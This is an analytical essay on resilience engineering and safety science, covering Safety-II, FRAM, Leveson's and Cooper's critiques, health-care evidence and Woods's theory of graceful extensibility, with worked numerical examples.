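Woods wanted organisations to get better at sacrifice decisions, in which they give up some production for safety before anyone has proved there is a danger. NASA could have made one in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket during another launch. Grounding the fleet until engineers understood the problem would have delayed construction of the International Space Station, and NASA kept flying.

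Such decisions are hard to defend because they always cost money and usually have no visible benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that one warning in 50 signals a real danger, that heeding a warning causes a delay costing $10 million, and that ignoring a real one destroys a $3 billion spacecraft. Heeding all 50 warnings costs $500 million, a sixth of the loss from ignoring them, even before counting the lives of the crew. Yet 49 of the 50 delays will look wasted, and a manager whose superiors judge each delay separately will soon learn not to order any.

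In practice nobody knows what share of warnings is real, and an agency that acts on every warning will never launch anything. But photographs of the wing would have taken little effort, would have reduced the uncertainty, and might have saved the crew. In an analysis the Board requested, NASA later concluded that if it had discovered the hole early in the flight, a second shuttle might have reached Columbia before its supplies ran out, though at considerable risk.

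Woods thought that managers needed help from a safety office that was independent of production but involved in everyday decisions. It should be well informed about the work and able to tell managers things they did not already know. Independence and involvement are hard to combine, because an office that takes part in daily decisions may come to share the priorities of the people it is supposed to check, while one that stays apart may hear about problems too late.

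### Söderköping and the four abilities

In October 2004, fourteen senior researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, to discuss what this new approach should be. According to a review by Evans (2006) in *Resilience Engineering*, Sweden's civil aviation authority and nuclear inspectorate paid for the symposium, which produced a book of 21 papers. The participants wanted to detect an organisation's drift toward failure, which Rasmussen had described, before an accident exposed it. They acknowledged that nobody had a model of drift that an organisation could use for this.

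*Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006) is a collection of papers edited by Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson. Its central claim is that failure usually results from the adaptations people need to make in a complicated world, rather than from something breaking. People and organisations constantly adjust to current conditions, and because their time and resources are limited, their adjustments are always approximate. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later became one of the sharpest critics of Hollnagel's version of these ideas.

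Resilience sounds like a quality that an organisation either has or lacks, but in Hollnagel's *Resilience Engineering*, a page on his website, he describes it as a way of performing. He broke this performance down into four abilities. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, illustrate them with a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic:

- **Respond.** The hospital changes staff schedules and moves non-urgent services into the community to free up capacity.
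- **Monitor.** It tracks how many COVID-19 patients it has admitted and how many staff are off sick.
- **Learn.** After each wave of infections, staff work out which of their measures helped and why.
- **Anticipate.** It forecasts how rising infections will affect its capacity over the longer term.

The abilities depend on one another. A hospital that does not monitor its staffing will respond late, and one that learns nothing from the first wave will anticipate the second poorly. NASA engineers tried to monitor the wing, but managers had learned the wrong lesson from earlier flights, that foam was harmless, and saw no need for the photographs. Without them, NASA had no confirmed damage to respond to.

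Hollnagel also devised the Resilience Analysis Grid, a questionnaire with which an organisation can rate itself on each ability. The ratings can help staff find something to work on, but they are poor evidence of safety, because an organisation that misjudges its risks will probably misjudge its abilities too. For example, NASA's managers might well have rated the agency highly on learning in 2002, the year before the Columbia accident.

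Hollnagel proposed the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in a 2009 book to explain why competent people take short cuts. Thoroughness means taking the time to prepare and check, and efficiency means doing the job with as little time and effort as possible, so nobody can maximise both. When demand rises or a deadline approaches, people skip the checks that rarely reveal a problem, and usually nothing goes wrong. An investigator may later call a missing check an error, although skipping it had helped people get the work done on hundreds of other days.

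Official rules often don't account for this trade-off. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on hospital safety by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), describes clinical guidelines of fifty pages or more for common complaints such as headache and asthma. An emergency doctor who read and applied the whole guideline for each patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force.

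The trade-off is easy to recognise, and after an accident anyone can say that the balance was wrong, but it is hard to use for prediction. It implies that people under pressure will check less, but not how much less or how much checking a given job needs.

### The argument for Safety-II

Hollnagel and colleagues built these ideas into a new definition of safety, which they call Safety-II. Under the usual definition, which they call Safety-I, an organisation is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, so its safety staff look for failures, trace their causes, and remove the causes or put barriers in the way. Under Safety-II, an organisation is safe when as many things as possible go right, so its safety staff study how people make ordinary work succeed and try to make that easier.

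They argue that if one operation in 10,000 fails, an organisation that studies only failures ignores the other 9,999. They add that successes and failures both arise from the adjustments people make to procedures. These adjustments usually work but occasionally combine badly, so forbidding them would prevent many successes along with the failures, and anyone who wants to understand a failure should first find out how the job normally goes well.

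The ratio shows that successes are plentiful, but not that each is informative. People may learn no more from 9,999 nearly identical operations than from the first ten. The ratio is also only an illustration. Hollnagel and colleagues put the actual failure rate for hospital patients at a few percent, and as high as 10 percent depending on how one counts.

The claim that success and failure have the same sources is partly true. Sometimes a part breaks, as the relief valve at Three Mile Island did, and Hollnagel and colleagues accept that failures and malfunctions explain some bad outcomes. Adjustments can also appear in both successes and failures without being equally common in each. Suppose that a hospital gives a million doses of a drug and 100 of them harm a patient. Nurses skipped a barcode scan before 90 of the harmful doses and before 30 percent of the harmless ones, or about 300,000.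 Skipping the scan nearly always turns out fine, but an investigator who looks only at the harmful doses would blame it.

Calculating the risk requires both groups of cases. A dose given without a scan causes harm about once in 3,300 times, and a dose given with one about once in 70,000, so skipping the scan is associated with a risk about 21 times as high. The investigator needs the 30 percent figure to calculate this, which supports studying ordinary work. The result also shows that ordinary work has to be compared with failures, and that some common adjustments should be stopped.

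Another difficulty is what "going right" means. If every operation either goes right or goes wrong, more of one always means less of the other, so Safety-I and Safety-II set the same target. If "going right" also covers things like output and punctuality, the targets differ, but a factory could then improve its Safety-II score by producing more while becoming more dangerous. The new definition seems much more useful as advice about where to look than as a measure.

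#### What routine success reveals about rare disasters

Hollnagel and colleagues advise organisations to choose which events to study by frequency rather than severity. Small, frequent events are easier to understand and change, and together they may do more damage than one big accident. The advice is sensible for hospital infections or medication mix-ups, which are both frequent and harmful, but it is riskier for organisations whose main worry is a catastrophe.

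A long run of successes is weak evidence about rare events. After *n* attempts without a disaster, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 3/*n*. Between the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the loss of Columbia, shuttles landed safely 87 times in a row. On that record alone, the chance of losing a shuttle could have been as high as 3/87, or one in 29 flights. Showing by the same rule that the chance of disaster is below one in a million would take about three million safe attempts.

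Looking closely at successes can reveal much more than counting them. NASA had pictures of falling foam from dozens of flights that ended well, so an engineer who asked what a larger piece could do to a wing would have had plenty of evidence to study. This is a good argument for studying successful flights. But the engineer would have needed a particular danger in mind. A general wish to learn from success would have helped little, since NASA's managers sincerely believed they had learned from it.

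Safety-II also has to account for industries that became very safe by studying failure. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, an earlier EUROCONTROL white paper on air traffic, opens by reporting that 2012 was the safest year on record for airlines, even though traffic had kept growing. Airlines achieved this largely by investigating accidents and designing out their causes. EUROCONTROL argued that further growth would require further improvement, and an industry with few accidents left to study may have to look elsewhere for it. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves say that well-understood industries such as aviation need only small adjustments, and that the case for Safety-II is stronger in hospitals, where staff often cannot postpone work when conditions are bad.

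### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method

Studying everyday work requires a way to describe it. Hollnagel's is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, which he set out fully in a 2012 book. An analyst interviews and watches the people who do a job, and then divides the job into functions, meaning things that someone or something has to do. Each function has six aspects. For a nurse giving insulin before lunch to a patient with diabetes, they could be:

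- **Input**, which starts the function: the dose that someone has worked out.
- **Output**, which the function produces: a patient with insulin in the bloodstream.
- **Precondition**, which must hold before it begins: the nurse has confirmed who the patient is.
- **Resource**, which it uses: the insulin pen and a few minutes of the nurse's attention.
- **Control**, which guides it: the ward's insulin protocol.
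- **Time**, which limits when it can happen: shortly before the patient eats.

The analyst then links the functions. The output of one becomes the input of another, or its precondition, resource, control or time limit. Next comes the question of how each function varies on ordinary days, mainly in its timing and precision. In a simplified, invented version of the insulin task, five functions might look like this:

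| Function | Main link to the others | How it varies on ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| Measure blood sugar | Its output is the input for working out the dose | The nurse measures everyone in one early round to save time |
| Work out the dose | Its output is the input for giving insulin | The nurse uses the early reading |
| Deliver lunch | It sets the time for giving insulin | The trolley sometimes comes 40 minutes late |
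| Give insulin | Its output is the input for checking the patient | The nurse goes by the usual lunch hour and does not wait for the trolley |
| Check the patient | It uses the same nurse as the other tasks | The check comes later when the ward is busy |

On most days this works. On a bad day, the nurse measures a patient's blood sugar at 11:00, while a mid-morning snack is still keeping it high, and calculates a larger dose to bring it down. She gives the insulin at 11:45 because lunch usually arrives at noon, but this time it comes at 12:40. By then the patient has had too much insulin and no food for nearly an hour, and his blood sugar has fallen dangerously low. The nurse would normally have noticed, but she is busy with someone else. An investigator looking for a broken component would find none, and every shortcut had been reasonable on other days.

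Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with small pushes that build up into a large swing when they are timed right. The links make the variations coincide more often than they would by chance. Suppose an early reading, a late lunch and a late check each happen one day in ten. If they were independent, all three would coincide on one day in 1,000. But if one day in ten is busy, and each happens on 55 percent of busy days and 5 percent of other days, all three coincide about one day in 60, even though each still happens one day in ten overall.

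The standard method gives the analyst a diagram of links and a judgement about which combinations look dangerous, rather than numbers like these, so two analysts may divide the same job differently and reach different conclusions. Its practical value is that it records details that written procedures leave out. Verhagen and colleagues describe a hospital secretary who kept a personal checklist of how patients should take blood thinners around the time of surgery, although this was not formally her responsibility. When a treatment plan looked unusual, she phoned the doctors to ask whether they meant it. A manager who did not know about the checklist could remove an important safeguard by reorganising her job.

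FRAM is less helpful once the diagram is finished. Hollnagel advises dampening variability that threatens to get out of control. Verhagen and colleagues point out that this sounds much like Safety-I, and that the method offers little guidance on how to dampen variability without restricting what people do. On the insulin ward, for example, the obvious remedy is a rule that nobody gives insulin until the tray is at the bedside.

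### Leveson's and Cooper's objections

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) called Safety-II "a giant step backward" and argued that Safety-I, which it was supposed to improve on, did not exist. In 40 years of work on aircraft, spacecraft and weapons, she had met no engineer who believed that designers could foresee everything. She wrote that safety engineers listed hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to a loss, and tried to design them out before anyone used the system, rather than waiting for accidents. She also objected that Hollnagel never defined "things" or "goes right". For example, a chemical plant can meet its daily quota, so that something goes right, and still be unsafe because it pollutes the neighbourhood.

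Leveson thought that safety staff could often identify a hazard without studying everyday work. If leaving a valve open after maintenance is dangerous, engineers can redesign the plant so that an open valve does no harm, without knowing how the crew does the rest of its maintenance. In *Safety-III* (2026), a later version of her argument written for health care, she gave the example of hospital staff who sometimes connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medicine or oxygen. A policy can make this rarer, but connectors that do not fit each other can prevent it.

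Leveson's own alternative, Safety-III, treats safety as emerging from how all the parts of a system interact, and focuses on the controls that keep those interactions safe. She stressed that a system can be dangerous even when every part works. When an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw in 1993, its software kept the crew from reversing the engine thrust because it had not registered that the aircraft was on the ground. The software worked as its designers had specified. Hollnagel agrees that a system can be dangerous even when its parts work, but he and Leveson each use this point to argue for a different approach.

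The charge that Hollnagel attacked a straw man is strong for engineering. Hollnagel and colleagues called Safety-I "reactive", yet their own description of it included risk assessment, which people do in advance. The charge is weaker for other fields. Leveson allowed that workplace safety came closest to his description, and she considered hospital safety piecemeal. In her table of how safety engineers work today, she also wrote that they explain accidents as linear chains of failures and look for a root cause, which is close to Hollnagel's complaint. Some rivalry was involved too, since Hollnagel and colleagues had listed STAMP, Leveson's accident model, among the products of Safety-I thinking.

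Leveson's hazard-first method can find the bedside-tray rule for insulin more quickly than FRAM can, because the rule follows almost directly from the hazard of active insulin without food. But a nurse with seven other patients cannot wait for a late trolley, so she may go back to relying on the clock. Someone who had studied the work would see that the rule needs support, perhaps a call from the kitchen when the trolley leaves. The two approaches complement each other here. The connectors are better than either because they remove the need for anyone to remember or adapt, but engineers can't find a solution like that for every hazard.

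Supporters of Safety-II have mostly replied by playing down its conflict with Safety-I. Hollnagel and colleagues had written in 2015 that the two views were complementary and that most harmful events were simple enough for familiar methods. Verhagen and colleagues accepted that safety science was too varied to fit under one label. They suggested standard procedures and checklists for repetitive, predictable work, such as the routine of a highly specialised clinic, and more freedom for teams whose patients have several illnesses at once. *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (Lawton, 2018) had argued against dismissing Safety-I merely because organisations had applied it without the systems thinking behind it. These replies make Safety-II easier to accept, but also a more modest proposal than a new definition of safety.

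They hardly address the problem of rare disasters. Leveson wrote in 2026 that most major accidents follow from the overconfidence that success brings, and that nobody can learn from success alone because accidents are rare. Aven noted in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II and Safety III* (2022) that the literature on all three approaches had dealt with risk only to a limited degree. This is a serious gap, because the dispute is about how to handle unlikely events.

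Dominic Cooper, a safety consultant in Indiana, criticised Safety-II and two related movements popular among safety managers in *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), a position paper that *Safety Science* included in its August 2022 volume. He found no peer-reviewed study showing that any of the three reduced incidents or injuries, although regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had taken up the ideas. He also complained that Hollnagel kept changing his definitions, and that supporters used Safety-I methods when they had an actual safety problem to solve. Hollnagel had himself described Safety-II in 2012 as a new perspective and not a new practice.

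Cooper also argued that resilience engineering defeats itself. He took it to mean that organisations should work as close as possible to the point of failure, which would require more controls and so more of the bureaucracy its supporters disliked. That reading fits badly with Woods's advice, in his work on Columbia, to give up production before reaching that point. Cooper's complaint about evidence is much harder to answer. A lack of studies does not show that an idea fails, but people who urge companies and hospitals to change how they manage safety should be able to show that the change helps.

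### Evidence from health care

Hospitals are the best place to look for such evidence because they adopted these ideas early and have a strong tradition of testing treatments. Yet Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Safety-II, found few examples of researchers developing and evaluating an intervention based on it. Researchers had applied FRAM in many settings but often struggled to show that the work they studied had improved afterwards.

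Reviews of this literature have mainly addressed other questions. Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Health Care*, searched three databases and books to learn how researchers defined and studied resilience in health care and what seemed to develop it. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* searched eight databases in February 2023 for practical ways to learn from success. It included articles that only described how someone had developed or introduced a tool, and even commentaries without data, but excluded articles mainly about FRAM. Hospitals can use such reviews to find things to try, but not to estimate how many patients would avoid harm.

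Verhagen and colleagues instead re-examined some well-known successes. In Michigan, the Keystone project reduced bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care with a checklist, a supply cart, and encouragement for nurses to speak up. Teams had to adapt the checklist to their own wards and rearrange their daily work around it, and Verhagen and colleagues suggest that part of the success may be due to this adaptation rather than to the standard procedure. They read the surgical safety checklist similarly, as a chance for a team to discuss what might happen as well as a test of compliance. Both readings are plausible, but neither project set out to test them. Comparing wards that adapt a checklist with wards that must use it unchanged would be more informative.

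What to measure is also disputed. Safety-I is judged by counting harmful events, and it seems odd to judge Safety-II the same way. Verhagen and colleagues propose borrowing from education, where assessors use portfolios and structured reflection to judge whether someone has become more competent. Such methods might show that a team has become better at learning or anticipating. They would not show that patients are safer, because hospital staff could reflect more and still harm just as many people.

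Counting harm is feasible in hospitals. If 5 percent of patients suffer harm, a simple trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 4 percent. That is large but ordinary for a medical trial, though it would need more patients if it assigned whole wards to each method, because patients on the same ward have a lot in common. In an industry with one accident in 10,000 operations, a trial would need about 470,000 operations in each group to have the same chance of detecting even a halving of the rate, so the excuse that accidents are too rare to count is much better there.

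The evidence for conventional safety management has gaps too. *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five countries' experience because it was still unclear whether the formal systems that airlines use could make patients safer. Hollnagel and colleagues described progress in patient safety since 2000 as "glacially slow", and Leveson judged it limited outside a few areas. A hospital choosing between the two approaches therefore cannot assume that the older one works well.

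## The theory of graceful extensibility, 2006 to 2018

Hollnagel's Safety-II was mainly about why ordinary work goes well. In the same 2006 collection, Woods was more interested in what happens when events push a system past what it can handle. He defined resilience as the opposite of brittleness and built a theory around that definition over the next twelve years. He and his colleagues did some of their fieldwork in hospital emergency departments, where staff can't control how many patients arrive or what is wrong with them.

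### Four meanings of resilience

By the 2010s, "resilience" had become a popular word, and people used it for quite different things. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorted these uses into four groups.

Rebound is a return to normal after a shock, as when an emergency department clears its waiting room after a bus crash. Robustness is the ability to absorb a range of disturbances, which a department might achieve by keeping enough beds for an ordinary winter's flu. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise goes beyond what the department prepared for. Staff might turn a corridor into a ward, ask surgeons to help sort patients, and send minor cases elsewhere. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over a much longer period, as the population ages, budgets change and new treatments arrive. According to Surfing Complexity's *Plus c'est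 la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), Woods contrasted this with what happens to systems that adapt well at first but collapse when something else changes.

Woods thought that explaining resilience as rebound or robustness left out the difficult part. Two hospitals may recover from the same crash at different speeds because of what each could do beforehand, so timing the recovery does not explain how it happened. Woods wrote in *Resilience Is a Verb* (2018) that the ability to stretch or change a plan has to exist before anyone needs it. A department can become more robust by adding beds, which lets it absorb a wider range of events, but some events will still exceed its limit.

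### Why preparing for known events can cause brittleness

Careful preparation can itself make a system brittle, as the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle showed in *Highly optimized tolerance* (2000). In their model of a forest, a planner who knows where sparks usually land decides where to plant trees and where to leave firebreaks. The best plans concentrate the firebreaks in those places and fill the rest with trees. Such a forest yields a lot of timber, but a spark in an unexpected place can burn a huge area.

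The same reasoning works for a hospital. Suppose planners list the events that could overwhelm the emergency department and give event *i* a probability *p_i*. They have *R* units of protection to share out, such as equipment and training time, and they assign *r_i* units to event *i*. If the event happens, the loss is *r_i*^(−β), where β is a positive number that determines how quickly extra protection reduces the loss. The planners want the smallest expected loss:

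minimise Σ *p_i* · *r_i*^(−β), subject to Σ *r_i* = *R*

At the best allocation, moving a little protection from one event to another cannot help. A little more protection must therefore reduce the expected loss by the same amount wherever the planners put it. The reduction per unit is the derivative, β · *p_i* · *r_i*^(−β−1), so this must equal some constant λ for every event. Solving for *r_i* gives

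*r_i* = (β · *p_i* / λ)^(1/(1+β)), which means that *r_i* is proportional to *p_i*^(1/(1+β)).

In an invented example, planners believe that 64 percent of surges will come from flu and 36 percent from road crashes, and that a chemical spill cannot happen in their town. They have 14 units of protection, and β is 1, so the protection against each cause is proportional to the square root of its probability. The square roots are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

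| Cause of the surge | Probability planners assign | Units of protection | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.64 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Road crash | 0.36 | 6 | 0.167 |
| Chemical spill | 0 | 0 | Unlimited |

The expected loss is 0.14, and no allocation has a lower one given the planners' beliefs. But this allocation gives no protection against the spill. The loss from a spill is unlimited only because the formula divides by zero. In a real hospital the loss would be limited, though it could still be very large if contaminated patients walked in and the whole department had to close.

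Setting one unit aside for spills leaves 13 for the other two events and raises the expected loss from those by about 8 percent. If a spill with no protection would cause a loss of 10, one unit reduces that loss to 1. Reserving the unit is then worthwhile if more than about one surge in 840 is a spill.

The result is less worrying for events that are merely rare. With β at 1, an event a hundred times less likely than another still gets a tenth as much protection. The greater problem is events that planners leave off the list or wrongly consider impossible. Woods (2016) made a similar distinction in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, where a surprise shows that someone's model of the world was wrong and does not have to be improbable.

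Planners can't prepare for an unforeseen danger by adding "something else" to the list with a small probability, because each unit of protection in the model, such as a decontamination shower, is specific to one event. They would need something with many uses, such as nurses who can do several jobs or an agreement with the wards about who will take extra patients.

### Saturation and capacity for manoeuvre

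In Woods's theory, anything that adjusts to events is a unit of adaptive behaviour. A nurse, her emergency department, the hospital and the regional health service are all units. Each has some capacity for manoeuvre, the range of responses still available for future demands. A unit reaches saturation when it has used up that capacity while demands continue. The risk of saturation depends on how a unit's remaining capacity compares with what it needs to meet present and future demands, so a half-empty department can be at high risk if a major crash has just happened nearby.

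A simple queue, which is not part of Woods's theory, illustrates how quickly conditions can worsen near saturation. A department has one doctor, who sees patients in order of arrival. Patients arrive at random, and treatment times follow an exponential distribution with mean *S*, so a patient already in treatment still needs *S* more on average. A new arrival who finds *L* patients in the department has to wait for all of them to be treated and then for her own treatment, so her mean time in the department, *W*, is *S*(1 + *L*).

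The average number of patients present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If ρ is the load (the share of time the doctor is busy), the arrival rate is ρ/*S*, so *L* = ρ*W*/*S*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *W* = *S* + ρ*W*, so *W* = *S*/(1 − ρ). The following table assumes an average treatment time of 15 minutes.

| Load | Mean time in the department, in treatment times | With 15-minute treatments |
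|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 5 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 95% | 20 | 5 hours |
| 99% | 100 | 25 hours |

Load also affects how long it takes to recover from a surge. The doctor can treat four patients an hour. At 80 percent load, 3.2 arrive per hour, which leaves room to treat 0.8 more. If a crash brings in eight extra patients, the doctor catches up in about ten hours. At 95 percent load, catching up takes about 40 hours, and something else is much more likely to go wrong in that time.

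Real departments have several doctors and treat the sickest patients first. When many doctors or beds serve the same queue, delays stay short up to a higher load and then grow more sharply, so these percentages don't apply directly to a hospital. But the share of capacity still free is informative at any size. *A compartmental model to describe acute medical in-patient flow through a hospital* reports that bed occupancy in Britain's National Health Service rose from 87.7 percent in the third quarter of 2010/11 to 92 percent in the same quarter of 2019/20. The number of empty beds per hundred therefore fell by about a third, from 12.3 to 8.

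The doctor in the queue model also works the same way however long the line gets. Real staff change how they work as the department fills up, and most of Woods's theory is about their ability to do so.

### The ten statements

Woods set out the full theory in a 2018 paper. He started from two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops, and drew from them ten statements he called proto-theorems. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, 2022) lists all ten and applies them to a railway project. Most of the hospital examples below are invented, but a few come from *Colliding Dilemmas* (Stephens, Woods and colleagues), which brought together observations from several emergency departments.

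The first group is about the limits of a single unit.

1. Every unit has a finite capacity to adapt. An emergency department has only so many beds and nurses, and nobody knows exactly where its limit is, because this changes with who is on shift and how ill the patients are.
2. Some events will fall outside a unit's limits, and a unit that cannot respond to them is brittle. This is a separate matter from how well it performs on ordinary days. A department with short waiting times may still collapse when its computer records go down.
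3. Every unit therefore needs some way of extending its capacity as it approaches saturation. Stephens and colleagues describe departments that plan in advance which patients need beds and which can sit in chairs, so that staff can quickly turn to the patients in beds when a surge comes.

The next three statements are about networks, since a unit's limits depend partly on its neighbours.

4. No unit can manage the risk of saturation alone. Emergency staff can stabilise a patient with pneumonia, but they cannot free her bed until a ward agrees to take her.
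5. Neighbouring units can increase or reduce one another's capacity. One department gave up one of its five treatment areas to hold patients who were waiting for a ward bed, and the inpatient services agreed to supply the nurses. This freed emergency staff and also eased the pressure on the wards.
6. Each unit creates pressures on others as it pursues its own goals, and they respond by looking for a better balance among theirs. Insurance rules made it hard to get psychiatric patients admitted at weekends, so one department relaxed its standards for discharging them.

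The last group is about constraints that units cannot remove but can learn to work around.

7. A unit needs base capacity for ordinary days and extended capacity for when it is close to saturation, and the two compete for resources. Nurses who spend a day practising for a mass-casualty event do not treat patients that day. If the department cancels the practice, it can see more patients now but will have less to draw on later.
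8. Every unit is local, so there is no position from which someone could see and run everything. The nurse who sorts new arrivals knows the waiting room, while a manager upstairs knows how many beds each ward has.
9. Any point of view reveals some things and hides others, and people get around this by comparing several. A manager whose screen shows an empty bed may learn from the ward that there is no nurse to look after anyone in it.
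10. Units misjudge their own capacity and that of others, and have to keep correcting their estimates. They usually underestimate demand and overestimate what they can do. A department may plan to call in twenty off-duty nurses in an emergency, unaware that intensive care plans to call in the same people.

The statements about networks do not explain why a unit would help a neighbour at its own expense. *Essentials of resilience, revisited* (Woods, 2019) added reciprocity and initiative to the theory. A ward that takes extra patients tonight gives up some of its own capacity for manoeuvre, and it will be more willing to do so if it expects help in return. Initiative is the freedom of people near a problem to act without waiting for permission, which the Berkeley researchers had seen on aircraft carriers.

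### Three patterns of failure

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (2011), Woods and Branlat had already described three ways adaptive systems break down. They drew their examples from urban firefighting and crisis management, but all three patterns also occur in hospitals.

Decompensation happens when problems grow faster than a unit can respond, until it has no responses left. It usually has two stages. In the first, on a busy hospital afternoon, nurses skip their breaks, doctors stay past the end of their shifts, and someone borrows a nurse from a quieter ward, so waiting times hardly change for hours. The second begins when two ambulances arrive together, the staff have no way left to compensate, and waiting times rise sharply. Overtime and missed breaks would have given an earlier warning than waiting times did. Automatic controls can hide a growing fault in the same way,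 as Bainbridge had warned. Woods considered anticipation the main protection, which here would mean asking for help early in the afternoon, while waiting times still look normal.

Stephens and colleagues use "going solid" to describe a hospital that has lost its ability to absorb shocks. They borrowed the phrase from nuclear control rooms, where operators use it for a cooling system completely full of water, the condition the crew at Three Mile Island were trying to avoid.

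When units work at cross-purposes, each makes decisions that are sensible for itself but leave the whole system worse off. Stephens and colleagues describe a hospital where the intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatments. A policy requiring one nurse for every intensive care patient may have encouraged this. It protected the unit's capacity, but the emergency department had to look after critically ill patients for longer. Some emergency departments responded to such delays by moving admitted patients into ward corridors without asking the wards. Other units hide beds by reserving them before they need them, and an emergency department can turn away ambulances, which sends the problem to other hospitals.

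The evidence that this pattern harms patients is mixed. Stephens and colleagues cite research in which critically ill patients did worse after a delayed transfer to intensive care, but also a study in which patients moved to ward corridors did no worse. They acknowledge that a defensive move might sometimes improve the overall outcome, and they want researchers to look for such cases. They also note that cooperation takes time and effort, so a unit may reasonably decide to solve a problem by itself.

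The third pattern is persisting in outdated behaviour. Woods's example was NASA's handling of the Columbia foam strikes. Similarly, a hospital department that has always got through the winter by borrowing nurses from quieter wards may keep planning to do so after every ward has become busy. Sustained pressure makes such habits harder to break. According to *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, staff under pressure may know at first that a workaround raises the risk to patients, and may return to good practice when the pressure eases. If it doesn't ease, the workaround can become entrenched. An organisation avoids this pattern by revising its assumptions before a collapse forces it to, which is difficult because the old approach has usually worked well.

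### Whether anyone could prove the theory wrong

The most detailed test of the ten statements so far is Moerman's study of the Fyra, a high-speed train that the Dutch and Belgian railways introduced between Amsterdam and Brussels. After years of delays, it began carrying passengers on December 9, 2012. The railways withdrew it on January 17, 2013, after ice caused one train to lose a base plate and others broke down repeatedly. The railways had added a help desk for drivers and extra staff on the platforms, but they had no alternative ready in case the trains proved unreliable.

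Moerman broke the ten statements into 24 more specific patterns, looked for each in reports, memos and videos about the project, and found 21 of them. These matches are weak evidence for the theory, because most large projects that fail involve surprises, conflicting goals and too much optimism, and many other theories would predict the same things. The three patterns that did not match are more informative, because they concern the most distinctive part of the theory. Nobody on the project had thought in terms of capacity for manoeuvre or treated risk as a matter of how much of that capacity remained, and Moerman found no evidence for the distinction between base and extended capacity.

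The mismatches do not refute the theory either. Woods could say that the railways failed because they did not keep track of their capacity for manoeuvre, and Moerman thought this omission understandable, since nobody yet knows how to measure that capacity. But if both a match and a mismatch are compatible with the theory, the study provides little evidence about whether it is true. Moerman acknowledged that he had considered only one theory and one case, and that a single researcher had coded the evidence. A successful train project would have made a useful comparison, because the same 21 patterns might well turn up there.

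Some of the statements are hard to imagine false. No hospital, for example, has unlimited capacity or a manager who can see everything. The second statement looks more like a prediction, but it does not follow from Woods's two assumptions, because change could continue forever within the range a unit can handle. A clinic that gives only booked vaccinations might operate for twenty years without meeting anything beyond its limits. Woods must also assume that change will eventually exceed any fixed range, which is plausible for an emergency department but not obviously true of every unit.

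The theory also risks circular reasoning. In an abstract for a plenary lecture, the IEEE Control Systems Society presents as a fundamental discovery the claim that adaptive systems at every scale must be able to stretch at their limits to survive in the long run. If researchers infer that a hospital had this ability from the fact that it survived, and that another lacked it from the fact that it collapsed, no result could contradict the claim. To test it, they would have to measure the ability first and then see which hospitals survived.

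The tenth statement is probably the easiest to test. Researchers could ask the managers of 50 emergency departments how many extra patients their departments could take in three hours before the sickest began to wait too long, then compare the answers with what happens in real surges or realistic drills. Woods's theory implies that most managers will be wrong, usually by guessing too high. Accurate estimates, or estimates that were too low as often as too high, would count against the theory.

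The seventh statement is also testable, but harder to test. It implies that spending on ordinary performance reduces performance near saturation. A faster laboratory seems to be a counterexample, since it helps both on quiet days and in a crisis. Woods could reply that the trade-off applies to a fixed budget, and that a hospital that buys the laboratory has less to spend on preparing for surprises. That makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. Researchers could test it by checking whether hospitals that cut costs while maintaining ordinary performance cope worse with later surges than similar hospitals that made no cuts.

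Defenders of the theory have some reasonable answers. Woods called his statements proto-theorems and wanted others to test them. He also offered them as a common language, and a general constraint can be useful even if nobody can refute it. Two hospitals cannot, almost by definition, both use the same nurse at the same time, but an emergency plan may still assume that they can. Woods also pointed to a growing collection of case studies, including Meir Finkel's comparisons of armies that did and did not recover from surprises on the battlefield. Comparing successes with failures is clearly better than studying failures alone, but the researchers already knew how each case had ended, which makes it easy to find adaptability in the winners. At present the theory seems more useful for suggesting questions to ask about an organisation than for predicting which organisations will fail.

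### Measuring capacity for manoeuvre

Capacity for manoeuvre is easiest to measure in machines. Engineers know how far an aircraft's control surfaces can move, so an autopilot can calculate how much of that range it has used and alert the pilots before it reaches the limit. Avoiding saturation is a basic aim of control engineering, and in 2016 Woods and two colleagues demonstrated a flight-control method based on capacity for manoeuvre. A hospital has no single equivalent measure, but it could estimate its risk of saturation over a short period.

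For example, suppose a department expects five new patients in the next two hours and can take eight. It has three empty beds, it can move three patients from beds to chairs, and the wards have promised to accept two more. If patients arrive at random and nobody else leaves, the chance that more than eight will come is about 7 percent. If the wards withdraw their promise, the department can take only six, and the chance of running out of room rises to about 24 percent, even though nothing has changed inside the department. This illustrates why neighbours are so important in the theory.

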